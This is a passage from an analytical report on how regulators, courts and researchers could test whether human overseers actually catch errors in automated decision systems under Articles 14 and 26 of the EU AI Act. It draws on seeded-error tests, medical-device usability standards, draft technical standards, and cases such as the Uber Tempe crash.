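Other forms of selection make failures look rarer. A claimant may not know that a machine scored her claim, or may lack the money to sue. The Uber drivers had support from Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. Companies can also settle before a court examines the evidence, as Uber did with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

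The Tempe recordings show how much chance affects whether poor oversight is discovered. The operator's longest glance away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Nobody was crossing, so nothing happened, and her employer did not notice. If the road had also been empty the second time, her inattention would probably never have come to light.

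Uber's internal records don't show how common phone use was among operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. But managers usually watched video only after someone reported a possible infraction, and they kept records only when they confirmed one, so the 18 could have come from 20 checks or 2,000. Even a complete list of checks would overstate phone use if most of them followed a complaint.

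Knowing the outcome can also distort how investigators see earlier decisions. In a statement attached to the Tempe report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the accident, and some exists in this case. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, yet the driving system could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

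Researchers can use a case to identify which failures to look for in ordinary work. After the Amsterdam ruling, they could ask a platform for a random sample of 500 fraud alerts, including those that did not lead to deactivation, and check how often reviewers opened the trip records or contacted the driver. After the Tempe crash, they could sample video from uneventful shifts. Regulators are better placed than most researchers to demand such records. Uber told Reuters that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. To judge Uber's oversight, a regulator would also need to know how many low-rated drivers a reviewer considered and decided to keep.

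## Compliance tests and technical standards

Courts and accident investigators usually get involved after someone has suffered harm, but regulators can ask for evidence earlier. Before the benefits office starts using its scoring system, they could ask the provider to show that people like the caseworker notice when the system displays a wrong score. Later, they could ask the office to show that its own staff still notice wrong scores under a normal caseload.

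The AI Act already requires providers to include an assessment of their oversight measures in the technical documentation, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. For most uses in Annex III, however, the provider checks its own compliance before the system goes on sale. Article 14 does not expressly require a test with people, so a provider could document an override button without observing anyone use it.

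### Checklists and tests with overseers

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, the psychologist Markus Langer and his co-authors Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between a simple checklist and a full experiment.

An auditor's checklist would come almost directly from Article 14: someone has warned the overseers against trusting the system too much, they have attended training on its limits, and the system has a stop button. This is quick and cheap. But the auditor could tick every item in an office where nobody ever catches a wrong score, and so certify symbolic compliance. The list also has no clear end, since the auditor could keep adding items, such as the overseers' skills or the length of their shifts.

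In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while an examiner recorded whether they detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. The examiner could also compare several interfaces or working arrangements. Such a test gives direct evidence about oversight, but someone with experience of such studies has to design it and interpret the results. The results may also apply only to the setting tested. An overseer in an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, while one who reviews job applications may need training in ethical reasoning.

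Langer, Lazar and Baum point out difficulties that affect both approaches. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once, so examiners may disagree about which outputs an overseer should reject. The states described by psychological terms such as "aware" and "understand" are also hard to measure, as the rival measures of automation bias showed.

Another problem is deciding when to repeat a test. Regulators could require a new test after every software update, after every change of staff, or only when something seems to have gone wrong. A later version of the paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, lists this among the main complications.

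Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would save money, but an office that passes the checklist might never be tested, even if its overseers missed every error. Regulators could reduce this risk by also testing a random selection of the offices that pass, and always testing the systems that could do the most harm. Langer, Lazar and Baum did not try out either approach, so their proposal is still only an argument.

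### What a "yes" proves

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) presents a checklist for providers of recruitment systems, developed by researchers at Italian universities with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Its 94 items and 488 guiding questions cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and one annex. Six of the questions concern automation bias under Article 14(4)(b), and three of these illustrate how much an answer can establish.

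One question in compliance tests is whether the interface supports effective oversight and reduces automation bias. A "yes" can prove that the designers considered the problem and chose features to address it, but not that the features work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine learning system. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A provider who had added such explanations to help overseers could still have honestly answered "yes".

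Another question is whether more than one person oversees each case, and how they handle disagreements. A "yes" proves that a second person takes part, but how much that person helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose each of two recruiters misses 40 per cent of wrong scores. If their misses are unrelated, the pair will miss 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If they trust the same scores for the same reasons, the pair may miss 40 per cent.

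Providers must also say whether overseers know about the risks automation bias poses to applicants. A training record could support a "yes", but it would show only that someone had told the overseers about those risks.

None of the six questions concerns how often overseers follow wrong outputs. Other parts of the toolkit come closer. Under Article 13, for example, providers should explain how they verify that recruiters interpret the output correctly, and how often they test this. Punzi and colleagues also want developers to support their answers with evidence, such as evaluation results. The toolkit is therefore useful for organising a compliance file, and a provider could easily add a test with seeded errors. Punzi and colleagues leave a quantitative evaluation of the toolkit to future work.

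Deciding when to retest is also harder in their example, because the recruitment system relies on a language model from another company, which may update the model and change the scores. A provider that doesn't notice the update won't know that its old test results may no longer apply.

### How many errors an overseer must catch

Suppose regulators decide that a caseworker should catch at least 90 per cent of wrong scores, and an examiner tests this by planting errors among the caseworker's files. To be 95 per cent confident that the caseworker meets the standard, the examiner needs to plant 29 errors if the caseworker catches all of them.

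To see why, imagine a caseworker who catches exactly 90 per cent in the long run. If each error is an independent trial, her chance of catching all of them is:

28 errors: 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

29 errors: 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

With 29 errors, someone at or below the 90 per cent standard would achieve a perfect result less than 5 per cent of the time. If the examiner allows one miss, the chance of passing includes both a perfect result and a result with exactly one miss, so the test needs 46 errors:

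0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Ordinary cases needed if 1% of outputs are wrong | Chance of passing for an overseer who catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | about 2,900 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | about 4,600 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | about 6,100 | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | about 7,600 | 47% |

A system with an error rate of 1 per cent would make about 29 mistakes in 2,900 cases (third column). Examiners seed errors so that they do not need that many cases for each caseworker. A short test often fails caseworkers who are better than the standard requires. One who catches 95 per cent of errors would fail the 29-error test more than three times out of four (last column). A failed test therefore does not prove that an overseer is below the standard.

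The examiner must choose the number of allowed misses in advance. If anyone who misses one of the first 29 errors gets another 17 and passes by catching all 17, the chance of passing for an overseer who catches 90 per cent of errors rises to about 7 per cent. The files must also include enough correct scores to reveal false alarms.

The assumption that trials are independent can easily fail. If all 29 errors involve income figures from another person's file, a caseworker who discovers the pattern can catch the rest without much thought. Her perfect result would be little evidence that she would notice a child missing from the file or an outdated address.

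The examiner also cannot simply pool results from different people. Suppose ten caseworkers each receive ten seeded errors. Nine catch all of theirs and the tenth catches none. The pooled detection rate is 90 percent, but the claimants whose files go to the tenth caseworker have no protection. The 100 decisions also contain less information than 100 independent trials, because each person's decisions resemble one another.

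Finally, a caseworker who expects a test may read more carefully than usual, as she might with a researcher beside her, and her manager may give her fewer files that day. Catching all 29 errors would then show that she *can* detect them under good conditions. This is relevant to the provider's duty to make oversight possible, but it is much weaker evidence of what she would catch on an ordinary day.

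### Testing during ordinary work

Airports test security screeners during their normal work. A technique called Threat Image Projection places fictional threats among the X-ray images they examine, and screeners immediately learn whether they caught or missed each one. They expect tests but cannot predict when one will come, so they have a reason to examine every image. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for keeping overseers attentive. The benefits office could test its staff in the same way with fictional claims.

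The EDPS paper includes several other practical measures:

- **External audits** should cover the overseers as well as the software, including how heavily they rely on its output, whether they have enough time, and whether their managers welcome challenges to it.
- **Sampling** means reviewing a selection of decisions when there are too many to check individually. The sample should include different groups of people, and reviewers should look more closely at high-risk cases and those where the system is unsure.
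- **A second overseer** can review the first one's decision or decide separately without seeing it. Separate decisions reduce the first person's influence on the second.
- **Awareness checkpoints** are short tasks, such as a question about the current case or a simulated fault, that draw the overseer's attention back to the system.

Sampling finds mistakes after they have affected people, and errors in unsampled cases may never be found. Audit figures can also be hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that in 95 per cent of cases, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. As in Dane County, interpreting this figure requires knowing how often officers would have reached the same conclusion without the system.

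Auditors who look only at the software can miss the main obstacle to human oversight. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. The system would still have passed a check for an override function.

The EDPS ends its paper by calling for standard measures of oversight performance. Its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) offers EU institutions some possible measures, including the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. It also recommends planting anomalies regularly, recording how accurately and quickly overseers respond, and periodically testing the decisions they make without the system. The last test could show whether overseers are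 losing the skills they need to disagree with the system.

The EDPS says institutions should use the checklist for self-assessment, not as a formal compliance tool. It also warns against relying on overseers to make up for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should fix it before using it.

### The medical-device precedent

Medical-device regulators already expect manufacturers to test products with the people who will use them. A nurse who misreads the screen of an infusion pump may give a patient ten times the intended dose, even though the pump works perfectly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how manufacturers should address such risks in guidance from 2016. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a similar process:

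1. The manufacturer describes the users, the places where they will use the device, and its interface.
2. It identifies the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as entering the dose.
3. It tries early designs with small groups of users and corrects the problems they reveal.
4. It tests the final design with representative users in realistic conditions. They receive the training that real users would receive, and the test staff do not help them.
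5. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask participants what happened. The manufacturer decides whether to change the design and justifies any remaining risk.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. Its guidance draws on a 2003 study by the usability researcher Laura Faulkner, which compared the problems found by small groups with those found by 60 users. Random groups of 15 found an average of 97 per cent of the problems, and the least successful group found 90 per cent. IEC 62366-1 does not set a fixed number of participants.

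Testing with 15 people is often enough to reveal a confusing button, but not to show that mistakes are rare. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, there is about a 21 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 15 makes it (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Even if all 15 perform a task correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18 per cent. With so few participants, investigating why each mistake happened is often more useful than calculating a pass rate.

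Critics can also object that the manufacturer chooses the scenarios and interprets the results, and that a short simulation leaves out fatigue and months of routine. These weaknesses would matter even more for the caseworker, because the caseworker has to notice a rare mistake without warning, while the nurse has to perform a known task correctly.

The precedent shows that regulators can demand tests with people without expecting every hospital to run its own experiment. It fits Article 14 of the AI Act best because the manufacturer tests the design of its product. Under Article 26, the benefits office would still need evidence that its own staff have the competence, authority and support to use that design.

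### The European and international standards

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers who follow a standard are presumed to comply with the Act only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to that standard. A testing clause in such a standard could therefore influence what providers do long before a court interprets Article 14.

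The numbering of the standards has changed, so older guidance can mislead readers. In February 2026, VDE still described EN 18229-1 as a planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The project now has three parts. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 1 as an unpublished draft on logging alone, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as the draft on transparency. Part 3, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight ("pr" marks a draft).

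DIN, the German standards body, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, interventions after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, measures that deployers carry out, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs.

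The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. This suggests that the drafters do not think warning overseers is enough. The effect will depend on whether the final wording of the testing clause requires a test with representative overseers, what it counts as a pass, and when providers must repeat the test. A provider could satisfy a loosely worded clause with a short questionnaire.

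The draft could still change or fail. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a draft on quality management attracted 1,288 comments and did not win enough votes at the same stage. It has since been published as EN 18286:2026, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and deal with comments in the next edition. If they do this for Part 3, any weakness researchers find in the testing clause may not be corrected until the second edition.

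The international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also a draft. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German comment period. As its title indicates, the standard offers guidance. Organisations could use it to plan oversight, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

National authorities have begun to advise companies while they wait. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) after a pilot with companies. One of its two running examples is a system that grants public aid. The guide lists "Forced error" among its awareness measures.

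### Should tests be compulsory?

While the AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher writing an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory randomised trials as part of the assessment of high-risk systems. The researcher reported an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researcher argued that lawmakers should accept that oversight may be impossible for some systems, and that if overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should put it into use in that form.

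Lawmakers did not adopt this requirement. Green made a related proposal that government agencies should have to show evidence that their planned form of oversight works, and let the public review that evidence, before they adopt an algorithm. This would place the burden on the agency, which is usually in a better position to run a test than the people the algorithm affects. Langer, Lazar and Baum also support concrete standards, because without them an organisation can look back at almost any arrangement and describe it as the best one possible.

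The main objection is the staff time required. If a caseworker needs five minutes for each file and one file in ten contains a seeded error, a test with 29 errors requires 290 files and takes about three working days. For 40 caseworkers, that is about 120 working days, plus the time needed to prepare the files and analyse the results. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the test would take each caseworker about 30 working days.

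Small firms would have particular difficulty. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that firms without a compliance department may hesitate to use AI if they cannot tell what the law requires. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a company with one recruiter and 200 applications a year would expect two wrong outputs a year. Observing 29 natural errors would take more than 14 years, by which time the company would probably have changed both the system and the recruiter.

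The cost of testing is easier to justify if the provider bears most of it. A company that sells the same recruitment system to 500 firms could test its interface with recruiters from several of them and share the results. Each small firm would then check only local conditions, such as whether its recruiter has time to read the applications and permission to reject the system's ranking. It could be reasonable to require large deployers and public authorities to test their own staff, because they make more decisions and a hidden weakness would affect more people.

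A compulsory test could still become another formality. Once providers know which errors examiners use, they can train overseers to recognise only those errors. Regulators would have to keep changing the test files and compare the results with independent reviews of real decisions, to check that overseers who do well in the test also catch mistakes at work.

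## Combining the methods and drawing legal conclusions

A caseworker who catches all 29 seeded errors in a test has shown that she can spot a wrong score. If her manager reprimands her for every override, claimants gain little from her skill, and researchers may need the office's logs and a frank interview to discover the problem. Even with the test results, logs and interview, somebody still has to work out whether the provider or the office has breached a duty. This is much easier if lawyers and other researchers plan the study together before collecting data.

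### Two plans for combining the disciplines

Metikoš proposed one way to combine the methods in *An Interdisciplinary Toolbox for Researching the AI-Act* (2023), a Verfassungsblog post about the draft law. Researchers would use legal and other normative sources to establish what oversight is for, and empirical research to test which measures achieve that goal. Computer scientists would then turn the results into design requirements.

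The goal comes first because Article 14 states it broadly. Almost any workplace has some risk to "health, safety or fundamental rights", so Metikoš recommends choosing one sector and looking beyond the Act. His example is AI that helps judges decide cases. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial judge. He reads it together with the Act's provision on automation bias and argues that one goal of oversight in court is to protect judicial independence by keeping judges from uncritically following a machine's output. Scholars can also use sources outside the law, such as ethical guidelines or philosophical accounts of a good judge's virtues. Metikoš insists that they name their chosen perspective and do not simply assume it is valid.

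If oversight is meant to protect judicial independence, the researcher has to find out whether judges formed their own view, as well as count wrong rulings. A judge who copies a correct AI suggestion without thinking has also failed.

Metikoš draws on research about news recommendation for the step from goals to design. Helberger and colleagues used philosophical theories to turn "news exposure diversity" into benchmarks that programmers could apply. Harambam and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they tried out controls for a news recommender. These studies show that researchers can translate a vague value into a design, but neither involved a person overseeing decisions about somebody else.

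The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Emerging Laws of Oversight* describes an Oxford research project with three steps: analyse how existing law mandates human oversight of automated decisions, test how actual overseers perform under that law, and use the evidence to suggest improvements. The legal scholar Johann Laux led the project, which the British Academy funded from September 2022 to February 2026.

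The two plans could lead to different conclusions about the same office. A test of existing law might end with the finding that every overseer is "aware" of automation bias. A researcher using Metikoš's toolbox would also ask whether that awareness helps achieve any of the purposes of oversight.

The Oxford project's article on automation bias, by Laux and Ruschemeier, belongs mainly to the first step. It analyses the law and existing psychological research but does not test any overseers. Their proposal that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it, fits the third step. They say the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive for every high-risk system. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists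 have verified.

A standard that referred to current research would avoid locking in an old theory. But a provider would need to know which findings count when it sells its system, and experiments on how often people follow AI advice have produced figures as far apart as 55 and 90 per cent.

Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that institutions should anticipate their failures. An experiment that Laux published with Fabian Stephany and Alice Liefgreen in 2023 is closer to the project's second step. In it, 307 people labelled images, and those with clear rules were more accurate than those with vague standards. This gives some reason to think that overseers would do better with a specific instruction than with a general duty to be vigilant, although labelling images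 is very different from watching a system that is usually right.

In 2009, well before the AI Act, Mathias Siems distinguished basic interdisciplinary research, in which the question is legal and other disciplines supply information, from more advanced kinds that take their question, their methods or both from another field. Laux and Ruschemeier's use of psychology to interpret "aware" is basic in this sense. An experiment with caseworkers is more advanced and requires someone on the team who knows how to run it.

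Wendy Schrama, a Dutch family law scholar, wrote in 2011 about the practical side of using social science in legal research. A lawyer has to find, select and weigh studies from a field in which she may have no training. In research on oversight, she could easily choose only the evidence that suits her argument. She could cite the bail judges whose overrides were mostly no better than random to argue that human judgement makes decisions worse, or cite the Dane County judges, who made fewer errors than the algorithm would have made alone, to argue the opposite. An honest review would include both and explain how the studies differ.

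A deeper difficulty, which Douglas Vick examined in 2004, is that each discipline has its own idea of a good question and an acceptable answer. Research that combines two disciplines can therefore look weak to researchers in both. A lawyer may find a careful experiment irrelevant because it does not interpret the statute, while a psychologist may regard a careful interpretation as an opinion.

### A protocol for a city benefits office

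Imagine that a city asks a team of researchers whether its benefits caseworkers can oversee a fraud score effectively. The team includes a lawyer, a human factors researcher and an organisational researcher. The screen shows a single number. A score of 80 may rest on complete records or on guesses about missing payslips, and the caseworker cannot tell which. The team could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the legal question.** The lawyer asks whether the provider has enabled caseworkers to interpret and override the score, as Article 14 requires, and whether the city has given them the authority and support that Article 26 requires. Where a phrase has two plausible readings, she writes down both.
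2. **Choose observable signs.** The team agrees to record separately whether a caseworker notices a wrong score and whether she corrects it. The lawyer checks each measure's construct validity against the legal text.
3. **Run a test with seeded errors.** The researchers randomly assign 20 caseworkers to the current screen and 20 to a new one that marks scores based on incomplete records. Each caseworker decides 60 files, 12 of which contain a wrong score.
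4. **Repeat the test during ordinary work.** The city introduces the new screen for everyone, and each of the 40 caseworkers receives six wrong scores over two months. Caseworkers can record doubts in a note that only the researchers see. Someone intercepts any planted error before it affects a payment.
5. **Examine the logs.** These show whether caseworkers spent about as long on each file during the test as they normally do, and how often they overrode scores before the study began.
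6. **Interview caseworkers and managers.** The researchers ask about particular files, especially those in which someone doubted a score but accepted it. The Joint Research Centre's team also held its interviews after the experiment, so that participants could help explain the results.

Before the test begins, the team writes a table linking each possible result to a duty and deposits a dated copy with an independent body. Otherwise a lawyer who already suspects the provider could read almost any result as evidence of bad design.

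| Result | Duty to examine first | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers miss errors on the current screen but notice them on the new one | Provider's duty to enable them to interpret the output (Article 14) | The city switched off a feature or ignored the instructions |
| They notice errors but accept the scores, and managers penalise overrides | City's duty to give them authority and support (Article 26) | The software makes overriding slow or unreliable |
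| They miss errors on both screens unless they have more time | City's duty to support them (Article 26) | The provider's instructions understated the time needed |
| They miss errors on both screens even with plenty of time | Provider's duty to make effective oversight possible (Article 14) | The city did not train them, or the planted errors were too obscure |
| They correct most errors in the test and at work | None on this evidence | The planted errors were easier to spot than real ones |

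Suppose the study produces these figures:

| Setting | Wrong scores planted | Noticed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, current screen | 240 | 84 (35%) | 79 |
| Test, new screen | 240 | 168 (70%) | 160 |
| Ordinary work, new screen | 240 | 150 (63%) | 48 |

Caseworkers noticed twice as many wrong scores on the new screen. The researchers assigned the screens at random, so the display probably caused much of the difference, which points towards the provider's design. In the test, caseworkers using the new screen corrected 95 per cent of the errors they noticed. At work, they noticed almost as many but corrected only 32 per cent of those. The provider's screen cannot easily explain that drop, because it was the same in both settings.

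If several caseworkers then say that their manager questions every override at the weekly meeting, and the minutes confirm it, the evidence suggests that the city is at least partly responsible. With only a laboratory test, researchers would have blamed the provider alone.

The protocol also has weaknesses. The private note may prompt caseworkers to look for errors, so they might notice fewer without it. Each row pools several errors per caseworker, so the 240 errors are not independent trials.

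### When the sources disagree

An office's logs might show that caseworkers override 1 per cent of scores, while every interviewee says that they correct the system all the time. The researchers should first check whether both sources describe the same conduct. As Raso found at Ontario Works, staff can change a result by changing what they enter, and a log may then record that they accepted it. The history of each file in the benefits office could show whether this happened. If caseworkers often changed the income field after seeing a score and then requested a new one, the interviewees were describing a real practice that the override rate missed. If such changes were rare, the interviewees probably exaggerated, or remembered the few corrections they were proud of.

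It helps if researchers agree beforehand which source to trust most on each point. A caseworker's impression of how often she overrides the AI should not outweigh a reliable count, but the count cannot disprove her statement that she fears her manager.

Some conflicts will remain, as when the caseworkers say that the manager punishes overrides, the manager denies it, and there are no minutes. The researchers should publish both accounts and explain what follows from each. If the caseworkers are right, the city may not have given them the authority that Article 26 requires, whereas if the manager is right, it has. A court could hear both sides under oath and decide whom to believe, but researchers have no such power. They also shouldn't blend the two accounts, because the result would match neither side's description of the office.

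### From a finding to a breach

Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if a difference at least as large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there was no real effect. This does not mean that the effect is 95 per cent likely to be real. Imagine that a regulator tests 100 interfaces, of which 10 really do make overseers miss more errors. If the test detects 80 per cent of the bad interfaces and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, the expected results are:

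bad interfaces flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8

sound interfaces flagged: 90 × 0.05 = 4.5

share of flagged interfaces that are bad: 8 / 12.5 = 64%

A civil court that asks whether a claim is more likely true than not might accept a probability of 64 per cent, but a criminal court should not convict on it. The figure would also change if bad interfaces were more or less common, even with the same significance threshold.

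Statistical significance is also a poor guide to whether a difference is large enough to matter legally. If overseers catch 60 per cent of 5,000 errors with one screen and 63 per cent of 5,000 with another, and the decisions are independent, the difference is significant but may not justify a costly redesign. If they catch 44 per cent of 50 errors with one screen and 60 per cent of 50 with the other, the difference is not significant, but it could still support a claim alongside the designers' emails and complaints from staff. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about what a drug company had to tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that reports of harm could be relevant even if they were not statistically significant.

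Averages again raise the problem of reasoning from a group to an individual. If a poor screen reduces the average detection rate of ten caseworkers from 70 to 50 per cent, every caseworker's rate may have fallen by 20 points, or four caseworkers' rates may have fallen by 50 points while the other six stayed the same. In the second case, the screen did not harm claimants whose files went to those six. The average can justify ordering the provider to improve the design, because that would protect future claimants whoever handles their files. But a court would usually need evidence about a particular claimant's own file and caseworker to award her compensation.

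Poor performance alone also does not establish a breach, because Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* oversight. Civil lawyers distinguish obligations to achieve a result from obligations to use suitable means. For example, a doctor who treats a patient properly has not necessarily breached her duty if the patient dies. Similarly, if the provider has made the relevant information clear but the caseworker ignores it because she is talking to a colleague, her error is weak evidence against the provider.

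For a duty to enable, the average caseworker's result on an ordinary day may therefore matter less than what a trained and rested caseworker can achieve with enough time. If even she cannot tell which scores rest on missing payslips, the case against the provider is strong. If she can but most of her colleagues cannot, the lawyer has to argue about whom the provider should have designed for. Article 14 also limits the duty to what is "appropriate and proportionate". Because the researchers in the example above built a better screen, the provider would find it hard to argue that one was impossible, but it could still argue that nobody knew of the problem when it designed the system.

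On Laux and Ruschemeier's stricter reading, biased decisions can themselves count against the provider. This reading is more persuasive when many overseers follow the same wrong outputs than when one does, because a shared failure is harder to attribute to one person's lapse.

Good performance does not prove compliance either. Experienced caseworkers may catch almost every error even though the city gave them no training and officially forbids overrides. The city could still be in breach of Article 26, which requires it to assign people with the necessary training and authority, regardless of their results.

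A legal conclusion also depends on who presents the evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Court of Justice of the European Union is reluctant to find facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In cases involving scientific uncertainty, it considered experts' credentials, their fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions. The city's researchers would therefore be wise to disclose who paid them, and to have the human factors researcher rather than the lawyer explain why a caseworker missed an error.

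### How far one Dutch pilot carries

Metikoš illustrates his toolbox with a pilot in the Dutch court at 's-Hertogenbosch. Manuella van der Put, a judge there, developed an AI system as part of her doctoral research and interviewed the paralegals who used it. They distrusted the system and often preferred not to use it. Metikoš suggests that a scholar could use this finding to question the need for a provision on automation bias in adjudication.

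The pilot began on 1 September 2018, according to the Council of Europe's *AI in the judicial system* (2018). The system extracted the facts of a case and ranked the ten most similar earlier cases. Van der Put eventually tested it on appeals against minor traffic fines. The system could check whether an appeal had met the deadline and suggest the most common outcome in similar cases. But Tilburg University's *Artificial intelligence can help judges improve efficiency and quality* (2022) reports that it could not yet apply statutes and case law on its own or decide what the facts meant in law. The judiciary had not put it into use.

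Paralegals may have been right to distrust a system that could not apply the relevant law, and their behaviour does not show how they would treat one that drafts fluent, well-referenced rulings. The pilot also began before courts could try today's large language models.

People's opinions of a system also don't reliably predict how it affects them. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially when those recommendations were biased. Similar evidence comes from what appears to be the same Dutch project. In *Justitia ex machina* (2024), which van der Put co-wrote, Kolkman, Bex and colleagues studied an AI system for traffic appeals at a Dutch court. They helped develop the system, collected interviews, observations and documents, and ran a user experiment in which using the system affected legal experts'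 decisions.

This result weakens the inference that people who distrust a system decide independently of it. It does not establish automation bias, because a system can also change a decision by finding a relevant precedent that the reader had overlooked. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know which changes were mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that court cases have no correct outcome independent of the legal procedure. In a traffic appeal, the researcher could plant a wrong date and see whether the paralegal noticed that the appeal was late, but it would be harder to plant a "wrong" judgement about whether the driver had a good excuse.

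The pilot supports a narrower conclusion than the one Metikoš suggests. Legal staff respond to AI in other ways besides over-relying on it, and a law that mentions only over-reliance may neglect algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether algorithm aversion and automation bias might cancel each other out. They could cancel out in a court's average figures and still harm individuals, if one paralegal accepted bad suggestions and another rejected good ones.

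Staff at another Dutch court, the Rotterdam district court, had a different experience. The court used AI to help word the reasons for a criminal sentence, but not to decide the case, as Advocatie reports. According to NL Times, the judges and clerk were positive about the results but had concerns about using public AI tools. This does not contradict van der Put's interviews, because writing reasons is a different task from suggesting an outcome. It shows how much legal staff's response can depend on what the AI is for.

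To test whether courts need the automation-bias provision, researchers could give judges and paralegals from several courts the same appeals, with correct AI suggestions in some and wrong ones in others. They would probably have to use simulated cases, because the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Dutch courts currently limit AI to low-risk administrative tasks and exclude it from judicial decision-making.

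### Is human oversight one thing?

Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), objects more broadly that researchers have treated human oversight as a single, generic thing. In his view, experimenters draw general lessons about performance from highly stylised simulations, and normative theorists praise human agency without examining real automation. Researchers who connect regulation with human factors, he argues, treat all examples of oversight as equivalent and then ask policymakers to devise a separate strategy for each system.

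Goldenfein instead distinguishes three legal forms according to how an organisation arranges work. The law may require a human to be a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". Each form gives the overseer a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation, and distributes accountability differently. A caseworker who signs refusals resembles a final decision-maker, and Uber's test operator in Tempe resembles a system operator. A supply chain input might be a contractor whose checks a company buys as one component of an automated service.

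These forms would change the protocol for the benefits office. If the caseworker signs each decision, the researchers should examine her reasons and her freedom to disagree. If the system pays claims automatically while she watches a dashboard, they should measure how quickly she detects a fault and whether she can stop the payments. If the city buys the checks from a contractor, they need to read the contract, because reviewers who earn a fixed fee per file have a reason to hurry that tests of the screen would not reveal.

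A detection rate from one setting does not automatically transfer to another, and the objection is right about that. It is less convincing as a description of all the research, because some studies examined specific settings. The HIIG team mapped how German banks divide lending decisions in practice, and Raso's fieldwork in Ontario, which Goldenfein himself cites, concerned one programme. Goldenfein also says that empirical studies consistently indicate that oversight does not improve system performance. The Dane County trial is an exception for at least some outcomes, assuming that unnecessary cash bail is a serious error.

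Stylised experiments can also help regulators anticipate problems with new kinds of oversight, a use that Goldenfein's criticism can obscure. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, both in image searches and among caseworkers and content moderators, regulators have some reason to expect the same from a new kind of overseer. They would still need evidence from that overseer's setting to estimate the size of the effect.

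Studies of a particular context can show who employs the overseers, what earns them a bonus and whom the organisation blames when something goes wrong. However, the legislature cannot determine what to require of 500 other cities from a detailed account of one, and Article 14 applies to fields as different as hiring, credit and border control. Researchers could partly address this problem by running the same protocol in several offices of each form. If marking incomplete records helped caseworkers, operators and contractors to a similar degree, a general design rule would make sense. If it helped only those who sign decisions, Goldenfein's distinction would be useful to regulators as well as theorists.

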